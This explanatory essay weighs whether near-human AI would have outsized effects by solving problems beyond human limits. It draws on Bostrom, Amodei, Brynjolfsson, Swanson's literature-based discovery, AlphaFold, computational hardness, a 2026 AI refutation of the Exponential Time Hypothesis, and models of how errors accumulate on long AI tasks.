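# Would near-human AI have unusually large effects because it could solve problems that people cannot?

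## What the argument claims

Near-human AI means artificial intelligence about as capable as a typical person across most mental work, though better at some tasks and worse at others. Many forecasts of its effects start from labour: if software can do a clerk's or an engineer's work for less than the wage, firms will buy the software and output will rise. Another argument starts from problems that people have failed to solve at any wage. Nobody can read a whole scientific literature, work on one question for three hundred years, or keep a million colleagues informed of everything each of them learns. An AI system might do all of that, and some forecasters conclude that near-human AI would change the world more than earlier technologies did. Their reasoning has four premises:

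1. Some valuable problems remain unsolved because human minds, lifespans and organisations have limits.
2. Near-human AI would not share those limits.
3. It could therefore solve some of these problems.
4. The solutions would have larger effects than cheaper human labour would.

The argument is about problems that are intractable in an everyday sense, meaning that people have not been able to solve them with the minds, time and organisation they have. Computer scientists use "intractable" more narrowly, and "computationally hard" is a clearer term for what they mean.

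The third premise does not follow from the first two alone. A system that lacks a human limit can still fail, either because the problem has some further obstacle or because the system is too weak at another part of the work. But a sceptic can grant that near-human AI would solve *some* intractable problem without conceding much, since one obscure theorem would be enough. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which concerns how much the solutions matter.

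### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. His reasoning relies only on machines designing better machines and doesn't involve unsolved problems.

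The philosopher Bostrom (2003) added the claim about solving problems in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field, and he found it "hard to think of any problem" that one could not solve or help to solve. His examples included disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also pointed out that after the first artificial mind is built, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence similarly, as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every domain of interest, and Karnofsky (2016) quotes that definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

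Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, summarized the idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By "powerful AI" he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It uses a computer and the internet as a remote worker would, and carries out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate tasks or on a shared one. Amodei expects such a system to solve very hard problems very fast, but he rejects the idea that it would transform the world within days, because experiments, data and institutions would slow it down.

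He used the image again in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, this time as a warning. Fortune (2026) reported his view that such systems might arrive within one to two years and might pose the most serious national security threat in a century. The argument is about the size of the effects, so it covers harmful effects as well as beneficial ones.

Bostrom, Good and Amodei all had in mind a machine much more capable than the typical person. Anyone who argues that near-human AI would have large effects has to show how a less capable machine could produce them.

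### What near-human AI would have that people lack

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats machine intelligence as a continuum and defines two regions on it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which makes it near-human AI. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people care about. In the report's illustration, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and an ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that matches experts in every field but does not exceed them falls between AGI and ASI.

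Even a median system would exceed people at some skills. To replace a person, a machine needs some minimum of every skill the job requires, and by the time its weakest skill reaches that minimum, its strongest may be far beyond anyone's. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which may be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough for the road in all conditions. The group doubts that much follows from this. People can often use a machine's strong skill long before the machine can replace them, as drivers already do with computer navigation. If so, people should be able to solve some currently intractable problems with machines' help before near-human AI exists, and that level of ability may not be a threshold at all.

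The differences between computers and brains give the second premise firmer support. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow with available computing power. The right-hand column below lists the corresponding human limits.

| Advantage | What it allows | Human limit it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current models take in several books within seconds | How much one person can read |
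| Processing speed | More hardware can speed up a line of reasoning or run many side by side | How much thinking fits into a career |
| Memory | A larger working memory, and recall of much of the internet | How much one person can hold in mind |
| Copying | Operators duplicate a system together with everything it has learned, and pause or restore it at will | The years it takes to train a successor |
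| Shared experience | Instances exchange full records of their work, and identical ones can pool what they learn directly | The slowness of explaining things in words |
| Freedom from particular hardware | A system moves to another computer, perhaps while running | Death and retirement |

Nothing in the table improves the judgement of a single instance. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that running more instances of a system does not make each one more intelligent. They think large organisations of such workers might still be far more capable than any member, but they treat how to organise them as an open question. They also name continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of today's models. A project lasting the equivalent of centuries would depend on those abilities, so being able to work indefinitely would not be enough to make a system a good long-term researcher.

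### Which problems the argument covers

Problems stay unsolved for different reasons, and the first premise picks out only some of them.

Some problems require more knowledge than one person can hold. Brynjolfsson (2022) observes in *The Turing Trap* that no brain can hold more than a small fraction of the knowledge needed to run a medium-sized business. People divide the knowledge among themselves, and then nobody may notice that two pieces belong together. Amodei's example is the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s. By his account, another 25 years passed before people realised that they could use it to edit genes in general. He takes such delays as a sign that more talented researchers would have made the discoveries sooner. However, some of those years went into laboratory work on how the bacterial system functions, so the limits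 of human minds do not explain the whole delay.

A problem can also take too long for people to solve. A researcher has perhaps forty working years, and a successor must first relearn what they knew. Or a problem can need too many people. Bostrom remarks that the scientific community performs intellectual feats beyond any individual, yet nobody can have a real-time conversation with it. No one can put a question to all of its members' knowledge at once. The argument covers problems that need too much knowledge, too much time or too many people, because in each case the obstacle is a human limitation that the table of digital advantages addresses.

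Greater intelligence may help less when data is missing. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose among them, and Amodei is unsure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a larger accelerator. Other problems are computationally hard. As they grow, the number of steps they require rises so steeply that no computer could finish the largest cases. Genewein and colleagues include this among the limits that apply even to a superintelligence, but they add that it often concerns worst cases and that approximate solutions often perform well in practice.

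Some problems persist because people's interests conflict. Two countries may both know how to save a shared fishery and still disagree about whose boats should stay in port. More thinking may turn up a deal that neither side had considered, but it does not make the side that loses out willing to accept the loss. Bostrom's list of problems that a superintelligence could eliminate includes both disease and poverty, although poverty persists partly because people disagree about who should pay to end it.

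Problems usually remain unsolved for more than one reason. Developing a treatment for dementia may require connecting findings from a dozen specialties, and it will certainly require years of observing patients. Near-human AI might connect the findings without removing the need for those years of observation.

### Why a solution might matter more than cheap labour

Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, distinguishes automating work that people already do from making possible what nobody could do before. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago to do every job in Greece, including herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics, repairing carts and bleeding the sick. Labour productivity would have soared and the Greeks could have lived at leisure, but their health and living standards would have remained far below modern ones, because even free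 pots and carts have limited value. Brynjolfsson argues that most of the value created since then lies in goods and services that ancient kings could not have bought at any price. To show how much work has changed, he notes that 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

The fourth premise is that the same contrast applies to AI. Software that keeps a firm's accounts at a tenth of the old cost resembles one of Daedalus's machines, whereas software that finds a treatment for an untreatable disease lets people buy something they couldn't buy before at any price.

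Brynjolfsson's own conclusion is hard to square with the argument. He credits the gains of the past two centuries mainly to technology that extended what people could do, and he thinks human-like AI is less valuable than machines with unfamiliar abilities, because it is designed for tasks that people can already perform. His evidence therefore supports the case for near-human AI only where such a system does something people cannot, so it would not apply to a perfect imitation of a typical office worker.

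In the Daedalus story, the list of jobs also stays fixed. If his machines had done the work of inventors too, new goods would have followed. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours makes this kind of argument in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, where AI replaces human labour in the most valuable fields, including research. Operators run between thousands and hundreds of millions of copies, on estimates that 80,000 Hours calls hugely uncertain, and innovation speeds up. The abundant labour then produces solutions to "currently intractable global problems". This makes the two arguments much more similar, since enough cheap research is a way of attacking hard problems.

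The two explanations still make different predictions. If labour is what matters, large effects should come only once AI undercuts human wages across many jobs. If intractable problems are what matters, large effects could come from an AI that costs more per hour than a human expert, provided it succeeds where hiring more experts had stopped helping. Brynjolfsson's history cannot show which is right, because it compares thousands of years of new goods with cheaper versions of old ones, and a few solved problems might easily add less than cheap labour throughout an economy.

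### How large, and compared with what

Karnofsky, writing for the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many forecasters use this standard. His more detailed definition allows for both arguments. AI qualifies if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition, or if it could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. It need not match people in every domain, because better-than-human performance in a few important ones could be enough.

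"Unusually large" can reasonably mean an effect greater than electricity's or the computer's on several measures, such as economic output, physical health, energy use and the capacity to make war. "Transformative" is the top of this scale, and a very high bar. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that electricity and the internal combustion engine profoundly changed daily life but did not, on their own, change the nature of civilisation as farming did or the long-run trends in these measures as industry did. One measure alone can mislead, because nuclear weapons, for example, permanently altered relations between great powers but would barely show on a chart of economic output.

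Katja Grace and colleagues raise two further difficulties in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021). A development looks bigger when more is counted as part of it, and "advanced AI" covers a great many inventions. It is also unclear whether to compare AI's effects with a world that has no AI at all or one that stays as it is now forever. A fair comparison would treat AI as broadly as historians treat electricity and set it against a future in which other technologies keep improving. However, better definitions may not resolve the disagreement. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether AGI will be transformative are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes societies, and only secondarily about the machines.

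An effect can be large without being sudden. AI Impacts measures suddenness by how many years of earlier progress a single advance equals, and calls a jump worth many years a discontinuity. Chess programs made one in 2007, worth a little over five years of progress, but it had little effect outside chess. The industrial revolution had large effects but took about a century in Britain. In 2003, Bostrom listed the possibility that superintelligence emerges within days separately from its effect on science. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the changes could come as a series of breakthroughs in one field after another, rather than in one step when near-human AI appears.

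## Problems too large for one person to hold in mind

Researchers build on earlier work, so each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. The economist Benjamin Jones named this difficulty in a 2009 article, *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. Newcomers can study for longer or choose a narrower subject. Specialists then need teams to cover what one broadly educated inventor used to cover alone.

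Jones found all of these responses in American patent records from the late twentieth century. Each decade, inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years, their likelihood of changing technical fields between patents fell by about 6 per cent, and the number of inventors per patent grew by about 17 per cent. Fields with more prior knowledge had larger teams and narrower specialists, but their inventors did not start noticeably later, so people seem to cope with a deep field mostly by learning a smaller part of it.

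Scientific papers show a similar trend. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Jones and Brian Uzzi studied about 20 million papers and 2 million patents and found that the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. By the end of the period, a team's paper was about six times as likely as a solo paper to receive a thousand citations. Some of the growth in team size has other causes, such as expensive equipment and looser standards for authorship. Teams are also an imperfect substitute for one well-informed mind. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans found in 2019 that large teams tend to develop existing ideas, while small teams more often produce work that displaces what came before.

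Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves used the same trend to argue against rapid progress in AI. They called it the "complexity brake" (quoted in Walsh, 2016, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*), meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. For people, much of the slowdown comes from training time. AI would largely avoid this because operators can copy a trained system, but the growing complexity of the subject itself would still slow it down.

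### Answers split between two literatures

A team can combine only the specialties that someone thought to bring together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 how connections between other specialties can go unnoticed. His example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut, usually in the cold. One group of medical papers reported that patients had unusually thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and blood vessels that narrowed too readily. A separate group of papers, on diet, reported that fish oil thinned blood, reduced clumping and relaxed blood vessels.

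Together the papers suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson found no one who had proposed this, and the two groups of papers hardly cited each other. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge" because the pieces had all been published but no one had put them together. He later found similar neglected links between magnesium and migraine.

Swanson had reached a good hypothesis by reading, but only a trial could show which patients it held for. In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a controlled trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in people with primary Raynaud's but did not help those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease.

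Such links go unnoticed because there are too many pairs of topics for one person to check. A catalogue of 10,000 medical topics contains about 50 million pairs, and a reader who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 4,000 working years. Even a specialist who knows both halves of an answer may never think of them together.

AI can reduce the effort of searching the literature. OpenAI (2026) describes modern research as fragmented across disciplines and limited by how much people can read and digest. In an account of scientists' work with GPT-5, the company also argues that larger general-purpose models get better at connecting fields and at searching by concept instead of by keyword. OpenAI sells these models, so its claims deserve some skepticism, but searching by concept does address the right problem, because two specialties often describe the same thing in different words and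 a keyword search then finds work from only one of them.

A model trained on both literatures will not necessarily connect them. Someone still has to ask a question that involves both, or pay for a search through the pairs. Such a search would also produce many false leads. If one pair in 10,000 pointed to a real treatment, the catalogue would contain 5,000 treatments. Software that found them all but wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other pairs would also give researchers about 500,000 false leads, a hundred for every real one. Swanson and others have built software to look for hidden links since the 1990s, and it has not transformed medicine. A model that interpreted papers more accurately would shorten the list of candidates, but each remaining candidate would still need a trial like DiGiacomo's.

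### Where scarce and abundant genius would go

If experts cannot pursue every promising question, some will be left for later, even if their answers would be valuable. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) presents an economic model of who should work on what, with two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers can only apply existing knowledge, with some uncertainty about whether it fits the case. Genius workers create new knowledge, at a cost that rises the further a question is from what is already known.

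Questions can be pictured as points along a line, with answers known at a few of them. Some open questions lie between two known answers, and others lie past the last one, at the boundary of the domain. Agrawal and colleagues find that when genius is scarce, it should go mainly to questions at the boundaries rather than to those midway between known answers.

Suppose answers follow a random walk along the line, so each unit of distance from a known answer adds one unit of uncertainty (measured as variance). Five units past the last known answer, the uncertainty is 5. In the middle of a gap ten units wide, the nearest known answer is also five units away, but the uncertainty is only 2.5 because the known answers on both sides narrow it down. A genius would travel the same distance in both cases, but would remove twice as much uncertainty beyond the last known answer as in the gap.

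The link between fish oil and Raynaud's resembles a midpoint, because researchers understood both sides reasonably well but nobody had connected them. On this view, talented researchers left the gap because they had better things to do, not because they overlooked it.

Agrawal and colleagues then add AI geniuses to their model. In the short run, human geniuses specialise in the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest, while AI can work on questions closer to it. In the long run, AI may displace routine workers completely if its efficiency approaches that of a human genius.

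This gives mixed support to the case for near-human AI. Cheap, moderately capable AI could answer many questions that people have left alone, as the argument's third premise requires. But scarce human talent has already gone to the questions whose answers were worth most for their cost. The remaining questions would tend to be less valuable individually, so AI would have to answer a great many of them to have large effects. The result also depends on why distant questions are so expensive to answer. Cheap AI would lower the cost if the money goes mainly to thinking, but would help much less if it goes mainly to equipment such as telescopes.

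Another difficulty is getting the right question to the right expert. Luis Garicano, the economist who wrote the *Comment on "Genius on Demand"* (2025), modelled this in 2000 in his work on how firms organise knowledge. In his model, most workers deal with common problems and pass the exceptions up to a few specialists. This reduces the training needed, but it works only if people recognise a problem they cannot solve and can communicate it easily enough. No patient or doctor had an unanswered question about fish oil to pass up. A "genius on demand" would also need someone to ask it the question, unless its operators let it look for questions itself.

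### AlphaFold and very large search spaces

Some problems are too large because they have too many possible answers, even when one person can understand all the relevant knowledge. Protein folding is an example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a typical chain could take about 10^300 shapes, which is too many for any person or computer to check one by one.

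For decades, biologists measured the shapes of proteins in the laboratory, often spending months or years on a single protein. By 2020 they had collected about 170,000 structures. DeepMind trained its AlphaFold 2 system on these structures, together with the sequences of related proteins from many species. Two positions in a protein chain that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded shape, and the system learned to use clues like this. In the 2020 international prediction contest, many of its results were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. By 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published more than 200 million predicted structures.

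AlphaFold learned from more examples than any biologist could study and compare. This let it focus on a small part of the 10^300 shapes a protein could take, instead of searching them all. Its success is good evidence that a machine can solve a problem that was too large for people to solve.

AlphaFold is weaker evidence about near-human AI specifically. It did one task and had nothing like the general ability of a typical person, so the breakthrough came years before any near-human system. It also depended on half a century of laboratory results, in a field that had agreed on a clear test of success. A learning system would have far less to learn from if a problem had an equally large search space but only a few dozen known answers.

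### The objection from computational hardness

Suppose a search takes twice as long with each element added to a problem. A computer a million times as powerful can handle only about 20 more elements in the same time, because 2^20 is just over a million. Walsh uses this as one of his arguments against runaway machine intelligence, since some algorithms need more computation than even exponential growth in performance can provide. The writer Ramez Naam similarly points out that many chemistry simulations are still out of reach, even though computing power per dollar has risen by a factor of trillions since the 1950s.

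The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes Naam and writes the objection out in steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are computationally hard.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problem is small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
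5. Slightly larger rewards have small long-term consequences.

Gwern disputes most of this, and the strongest objection is to the first step. Proofs of hardness usually concern an algorithm that must find the exact best answer to every possible case, including the worst, but people seldom need that. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, and the best general method takes roughly 2^n steps for n cities. Yet researchers have found the exact shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities, because that case had structure they could exploit. By 2007, they also had a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length.

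People can also change the problem. In Gwern's example, the owners of a warehouse robot that drives badly can paint lines on the floor so that it no longer needs to drive well. Naam had named protein folding as a problem with exponentially difficult cases, so AlphaFold is an awkward example for his argument. Real proteins fold in seconds or less, which shows that they, like AlphaFold, don't try every possible shape.

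The third step depends on how many elements the solver could already manage. Twenty more is a large gain for someone who could manage 20 but a trivial one for someone who could manage 10,000. The step also makes the wrong comparison, because computational hardness limits brains and computers alike. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that whether P equals NP (roughly, whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve) has no bearing on the gap between people and machines. A machine can outperform people without perfect answers if its approximate methods are better than theirs, and complexity theory gives no reason to think human methods are near the limit.

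Walsh accepts that heuristics (rough methods that usually work) often succeed on hard problems, but he expects some classes of problem to resist even good approximation. Genewein and colleagues agree that a useful limit on superintelligence would need results showing such resistance, but they describe current theory as much weaker on approximation than on exact solutions.

In October 2026 OpenAI strengthened that part of the theory by releasing an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about the limits of approximation. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that for a whole range of optimisation problems, it is hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard technique provides. One of them is Max Cut, which involves splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard technique guarantees about 88 per cent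 of the best result. Guaranteeing more for every network is now known to be hard, though engineers may do much better on the networks they actually have.

Cryptography is the clearest example of a field in which ordinary cases are hard too, because cryptographers choose their problems for that reason. Greater intelligence does not automatically break a well-designed cipher. Gwern replies that attackers rarely need to break the cipher, since they can steal keys, exploit bugs or tamper with hardware. In most fields, then, hardness is a reason to doubt that more computing power alone will solve a problem, but a poor reason to think that people have already solved everything solvable.

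### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many claims about hardness also depend on conjectures, and in October 2026 AI systems disproved an important one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a problem named 3-SAT. The input is a logical formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false. The formula is a list of clauses, each joining up to three variables (or their opposites) with "or", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps. Computer scientists then used this assumption to derive limits for hundreds of other problems.

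OpenAI announced a disproof on 26 October, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, and Anthropic released its own paper soon afterwards. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm replaces the exponent cn with a multiple of

n × log log n / √(log n).

This grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis and its stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, are both false. Other researchers soon simplified the argument. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof in an 18-page paper, as Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). They said the main ideas were their own and called ChatGPT invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches.

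The result also affects some other problems. In Cluster Editing, the task is to turn a network into separate, fully connected groups by adding or removing at most k links. Cao and Chen conjectured that a method existed whose running time grew less than exponentially in k. Others then showed that no such method exists if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. That hypothesis no longer stands, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proves that the method exists.

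Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem or Subset Sum, where one looks for numbers in a list that add up to a target. Translating either into 3-SAT creates so many extra variables that the gain disappears. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution must form one connected piece of a network. A natural translation of these needs about n log n variables, too many for the new bound to be an improvement. The algorithm also leaves open whether P equals NP.

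Most of the limits that researchers had derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) survive in slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) relies instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Under that hypothesis, no algorithm can solve satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^c) steps, where c is any fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithm is consistent with this because its exponent, though smaller than any fixed fraction of n, is larger than n^0.99 once n is large enough. Brunner and colleagues prove that many old results carry over with an arbitrarily small loss. For example, where ETH implied that a problem needed about 2^√n steps, the Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out 2^(n^0.49).

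The new algorithm makes no practical difference. Ignoring constants, it divides the exponent by √(log n) / log log n. This divisor is about 1.03 when n is a million and only about 2 when n is 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The computer with a million times the power could handle 20 more elements in the first case and 40 more in the second.

The constants make matters far worse. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates the problem size at which Anthropic's version overtakes the best earlier methods. Even after improvements, that size is about 2^420 clauses for formulas with as many clauses as variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general formulas, the size has more than two billion digits. Majdoddin also proves that adjusting the constants cannot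 fix this, because any algorithm with the same grid design needs at least about 2^6000 variables before it gains anything on general formulas.

The episode weakens the objection from hardness in one respect, since experts had relied for 27 years on a false belief about what no algorithm could do. Gwern's essay lists the possibility of such an error among the ways around a hardness result. The episode also shows that solving a problem can change little outside its own field. AI settled a central question about computing, but the answer hasn't made computers any faster at solving practical problems.

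### The abstraction barrier

A system might read the literature of every field and still think only in the terms it found there. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier and credit the hypothesis to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn mainly from text in which people have already turned experience into concepts, so they may be excellent at recombining those concepts but unable to form new ones. Lerchner also argues that computation alone *cannot* discover a basic concept, because doing so requires a being that experiences the physical world and can connect symbols to it.

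Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose engineers train a modern model on the usual amount of text, but all of it contains only the science known before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. However, a human scholar with only the same texts would probably fail too. Physicists needed new instruments and measurements as well as new concepts, so the example does not show a weakness specific to AI.

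The history of algebra shows that forming new concepts is different from recombining existing ones. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree and spent centuries looking for a similar one for the fifth, but no such formula exists. The concept of a group, which describes how the solutions of an equation can trade places, explained why. It then spread through the rest of mathematics and into physics. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes the general point, which it traces to Kant, that a new concept makes new thoughts possible as well as summarising familiar patterns.

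Aenugu (2026) argues in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* that human limits help people produce new concepts, which is a reason to think that AI might be worse at producing them. John Napier complained about the tedium of long multiplications before he introduced logarithms, and someone who could multiply instantly would not have needed logarithms.

Aenugu also gives a formal version. Someone who searches N ideas one at a time takes about N steps. Someone who can handle only C ideas at once has to sort them into nested groups, and the search then takes about C × log_C N steps. With a million ideas and a limit of ten, that is 60 steps instead of a million. A small working memory thus pushes people to organize ideas in ways that make problems easier. AI's supposed advantage here, the ability to hold a whole field in mind, could remove that pressure.

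Some incentive to use fewer steps would remain, because a developer who pays for a million steps of computing has a good reason to want 60. Aenugu herself suggests giving machines human-like constraints, and so treats the problem as one of design.

There is little direct evidence on the barrier. Aenugu cites an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which GPT-2, after training on language, did not come up with the concept of zero but learned it quickly from a few examples. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

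Recent mathematics offers better but mixed evidence. After an OpenAI model refuted a well-known conjecture, OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the tools it used as familiar, but their use in that area as apparently new.

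The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, by contrast, "invents a completely new bizarre code", Dana Moshkovitz wrote to her husband, Aaronson. Moshkovitz is a complexity theorist who had worked towards the result for much of her career. She wrote within a day of the release, before anyone had properly understood the paper, and she suspected that a proof using a more natural, known code might also exist. Still, a new code is more than a rearrangement of old ones, so it counts against the claim that AI can only recombine what people have made. It does not count against Lerchner's stronger claim, which concerns concepts such as force that people drew from observing the world.

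An AI limited to human concepts could still do a lot, because it would keep its advantages in speed and memory. Neither the fish-oil hypothesis nor AlphaFold's predictions required a new basic concept.

People's expectations also make some problems harder to solve. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks mathematicians made little progress on the conjecture that OpenAI's model refuted partly because they believed it was true. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that students and experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. Nobody knows how many such problems exist in other fields, where a wrong answer can take years to expose.

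## Problems that take longer than people can work or plan

Some problems take more time than people have. The claim that AI would do better on them often conflates three abilities: thinking faster, staying on one project for longer than a human career, and planning for outcomes decades away. A system could have any of these without the others. For example, it might think quickly but lose track of its work after a day, or work steadily for years but have little idea what effects a policy would have in fifty years.

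### Faster thinking and more copies

A problem that needed three hundred years of one person's thought would take about 600,000 working hours. An AI that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would need just under seven years. At a hundred times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, it would need about eight months. Both figures assume that the work is all thinking. Experiments would add time, because a faster mind still has to wait for them.

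Running many copies is another way to get 600,000 hours of thought. Ten thousand copies working at human speed would take 60 hours, but only if they could all work at once. Work is parallel if its parts can be done at the same time, and serial if each step needs the result of the one before. On a purely serial problem, only one copy could work at a time, so the other 9,999 would not save any time.

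Most projects contain some of each. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the serial part soon dominates. If a fraction s of the work is serial, N workers can finish at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

times as fast as one. When a tenth of the work is serial, ten thousand instances finish about ten times as fast, and a billion do hardly any better. At human speed, the three-hundred-year project would still take thirty years.

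Genewein and colleagues calculate that if hardware, investment and algorithms kept improving for another decade at the rates of the last one, operators could run more instances than there are people on Earth for every instance they can run today. These instances could do vastly more work in parallel, but work that has to be done in sequence would take less time only if developers could use the extra computing power to make the AI work faster.

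Copies of an AI can save more time than Amdahl's formula suggests, because much of a researcher's career is spent on approaches that fail. If twenty approaches look promising and each takes a year to test, one person might need twenty years to test them all, while twenty copies could do it in a year. Live Science reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. That is about 440 working years of agent time, although no line of reasoning in the run can have lasted longer than 88 hours.

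Trying more approaches helps less when all of them need ideas that nobody has developed yet. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. A thousand copies of Fermat working for a year would probably not have found that proof, because it depends on the theory of elliptic curves and modular forms, which mathematicians built up over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

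### Staying on one project

People already finish projects that take longer than a career by passing them to successors, but the handovers are slow and risky. Mathematicians spent decades classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries, in a proof of more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part had a serious gap, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith did not publish the missing argument until 2004. Some of the experts have been writing a shorter version, partly because the people who understand the original are growing old.

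An AI system would not retire partway through a project, but it can forget earlier work because its working memory holds only a limited amount of text. On a long task, it has to hand work over to itself by writing notes and reading them later. Developers also release new models every few months, so a ten-year project would pass through many of them, though each new model could read the whole record within hours or days.

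Cost may soon stop being the main obstacle to very long AI projects. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Organisations may therefore be able to pay for centuries of AI work before AI can do projects that long well, because a longer project has more chances to go wrong.

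### How errors accumulate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of the difficulty. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used results from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models on tasks that people have also attempted. He found that a constant chance of failure explained the results well: for each minute that a person would need for the task, the agent runs the same risk of failing. Every agent then has a half-life h, the length of task that it finishes half the time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is

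2^(−t/h).

A possible reason, Ord suggests, is that longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole.

An agent with a half-life of eight hours finishes an eight-hour task half the time and a 16-hour task a quarter of the time. An 80-hour project is ten half-lives long, so the agent finishes it about once in 1,024 (2^10) attempts. If each attempt runs the full 80 hours, one success takes about 82,000 hours of work on average.

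Suppose the same project is instead divided into ten eight-hour stages, with a reliable check after each, and only failed stages are repeated. Each stage takes two attempts on average, or 16 hours, so the whole project takes about 160 hours. In general, a project of length T divided into stages of length s takes T × 2^(s/h) hours on average.

| Length of each stage | Number of stages | Average work to finish the 80-hour project |
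|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 1 | about 82,000 hours |
| 16 hours | 5 | 320 hours |
| 8 hours | 10 | 160 hours |
| 4 hours | 20 | 113 hours |
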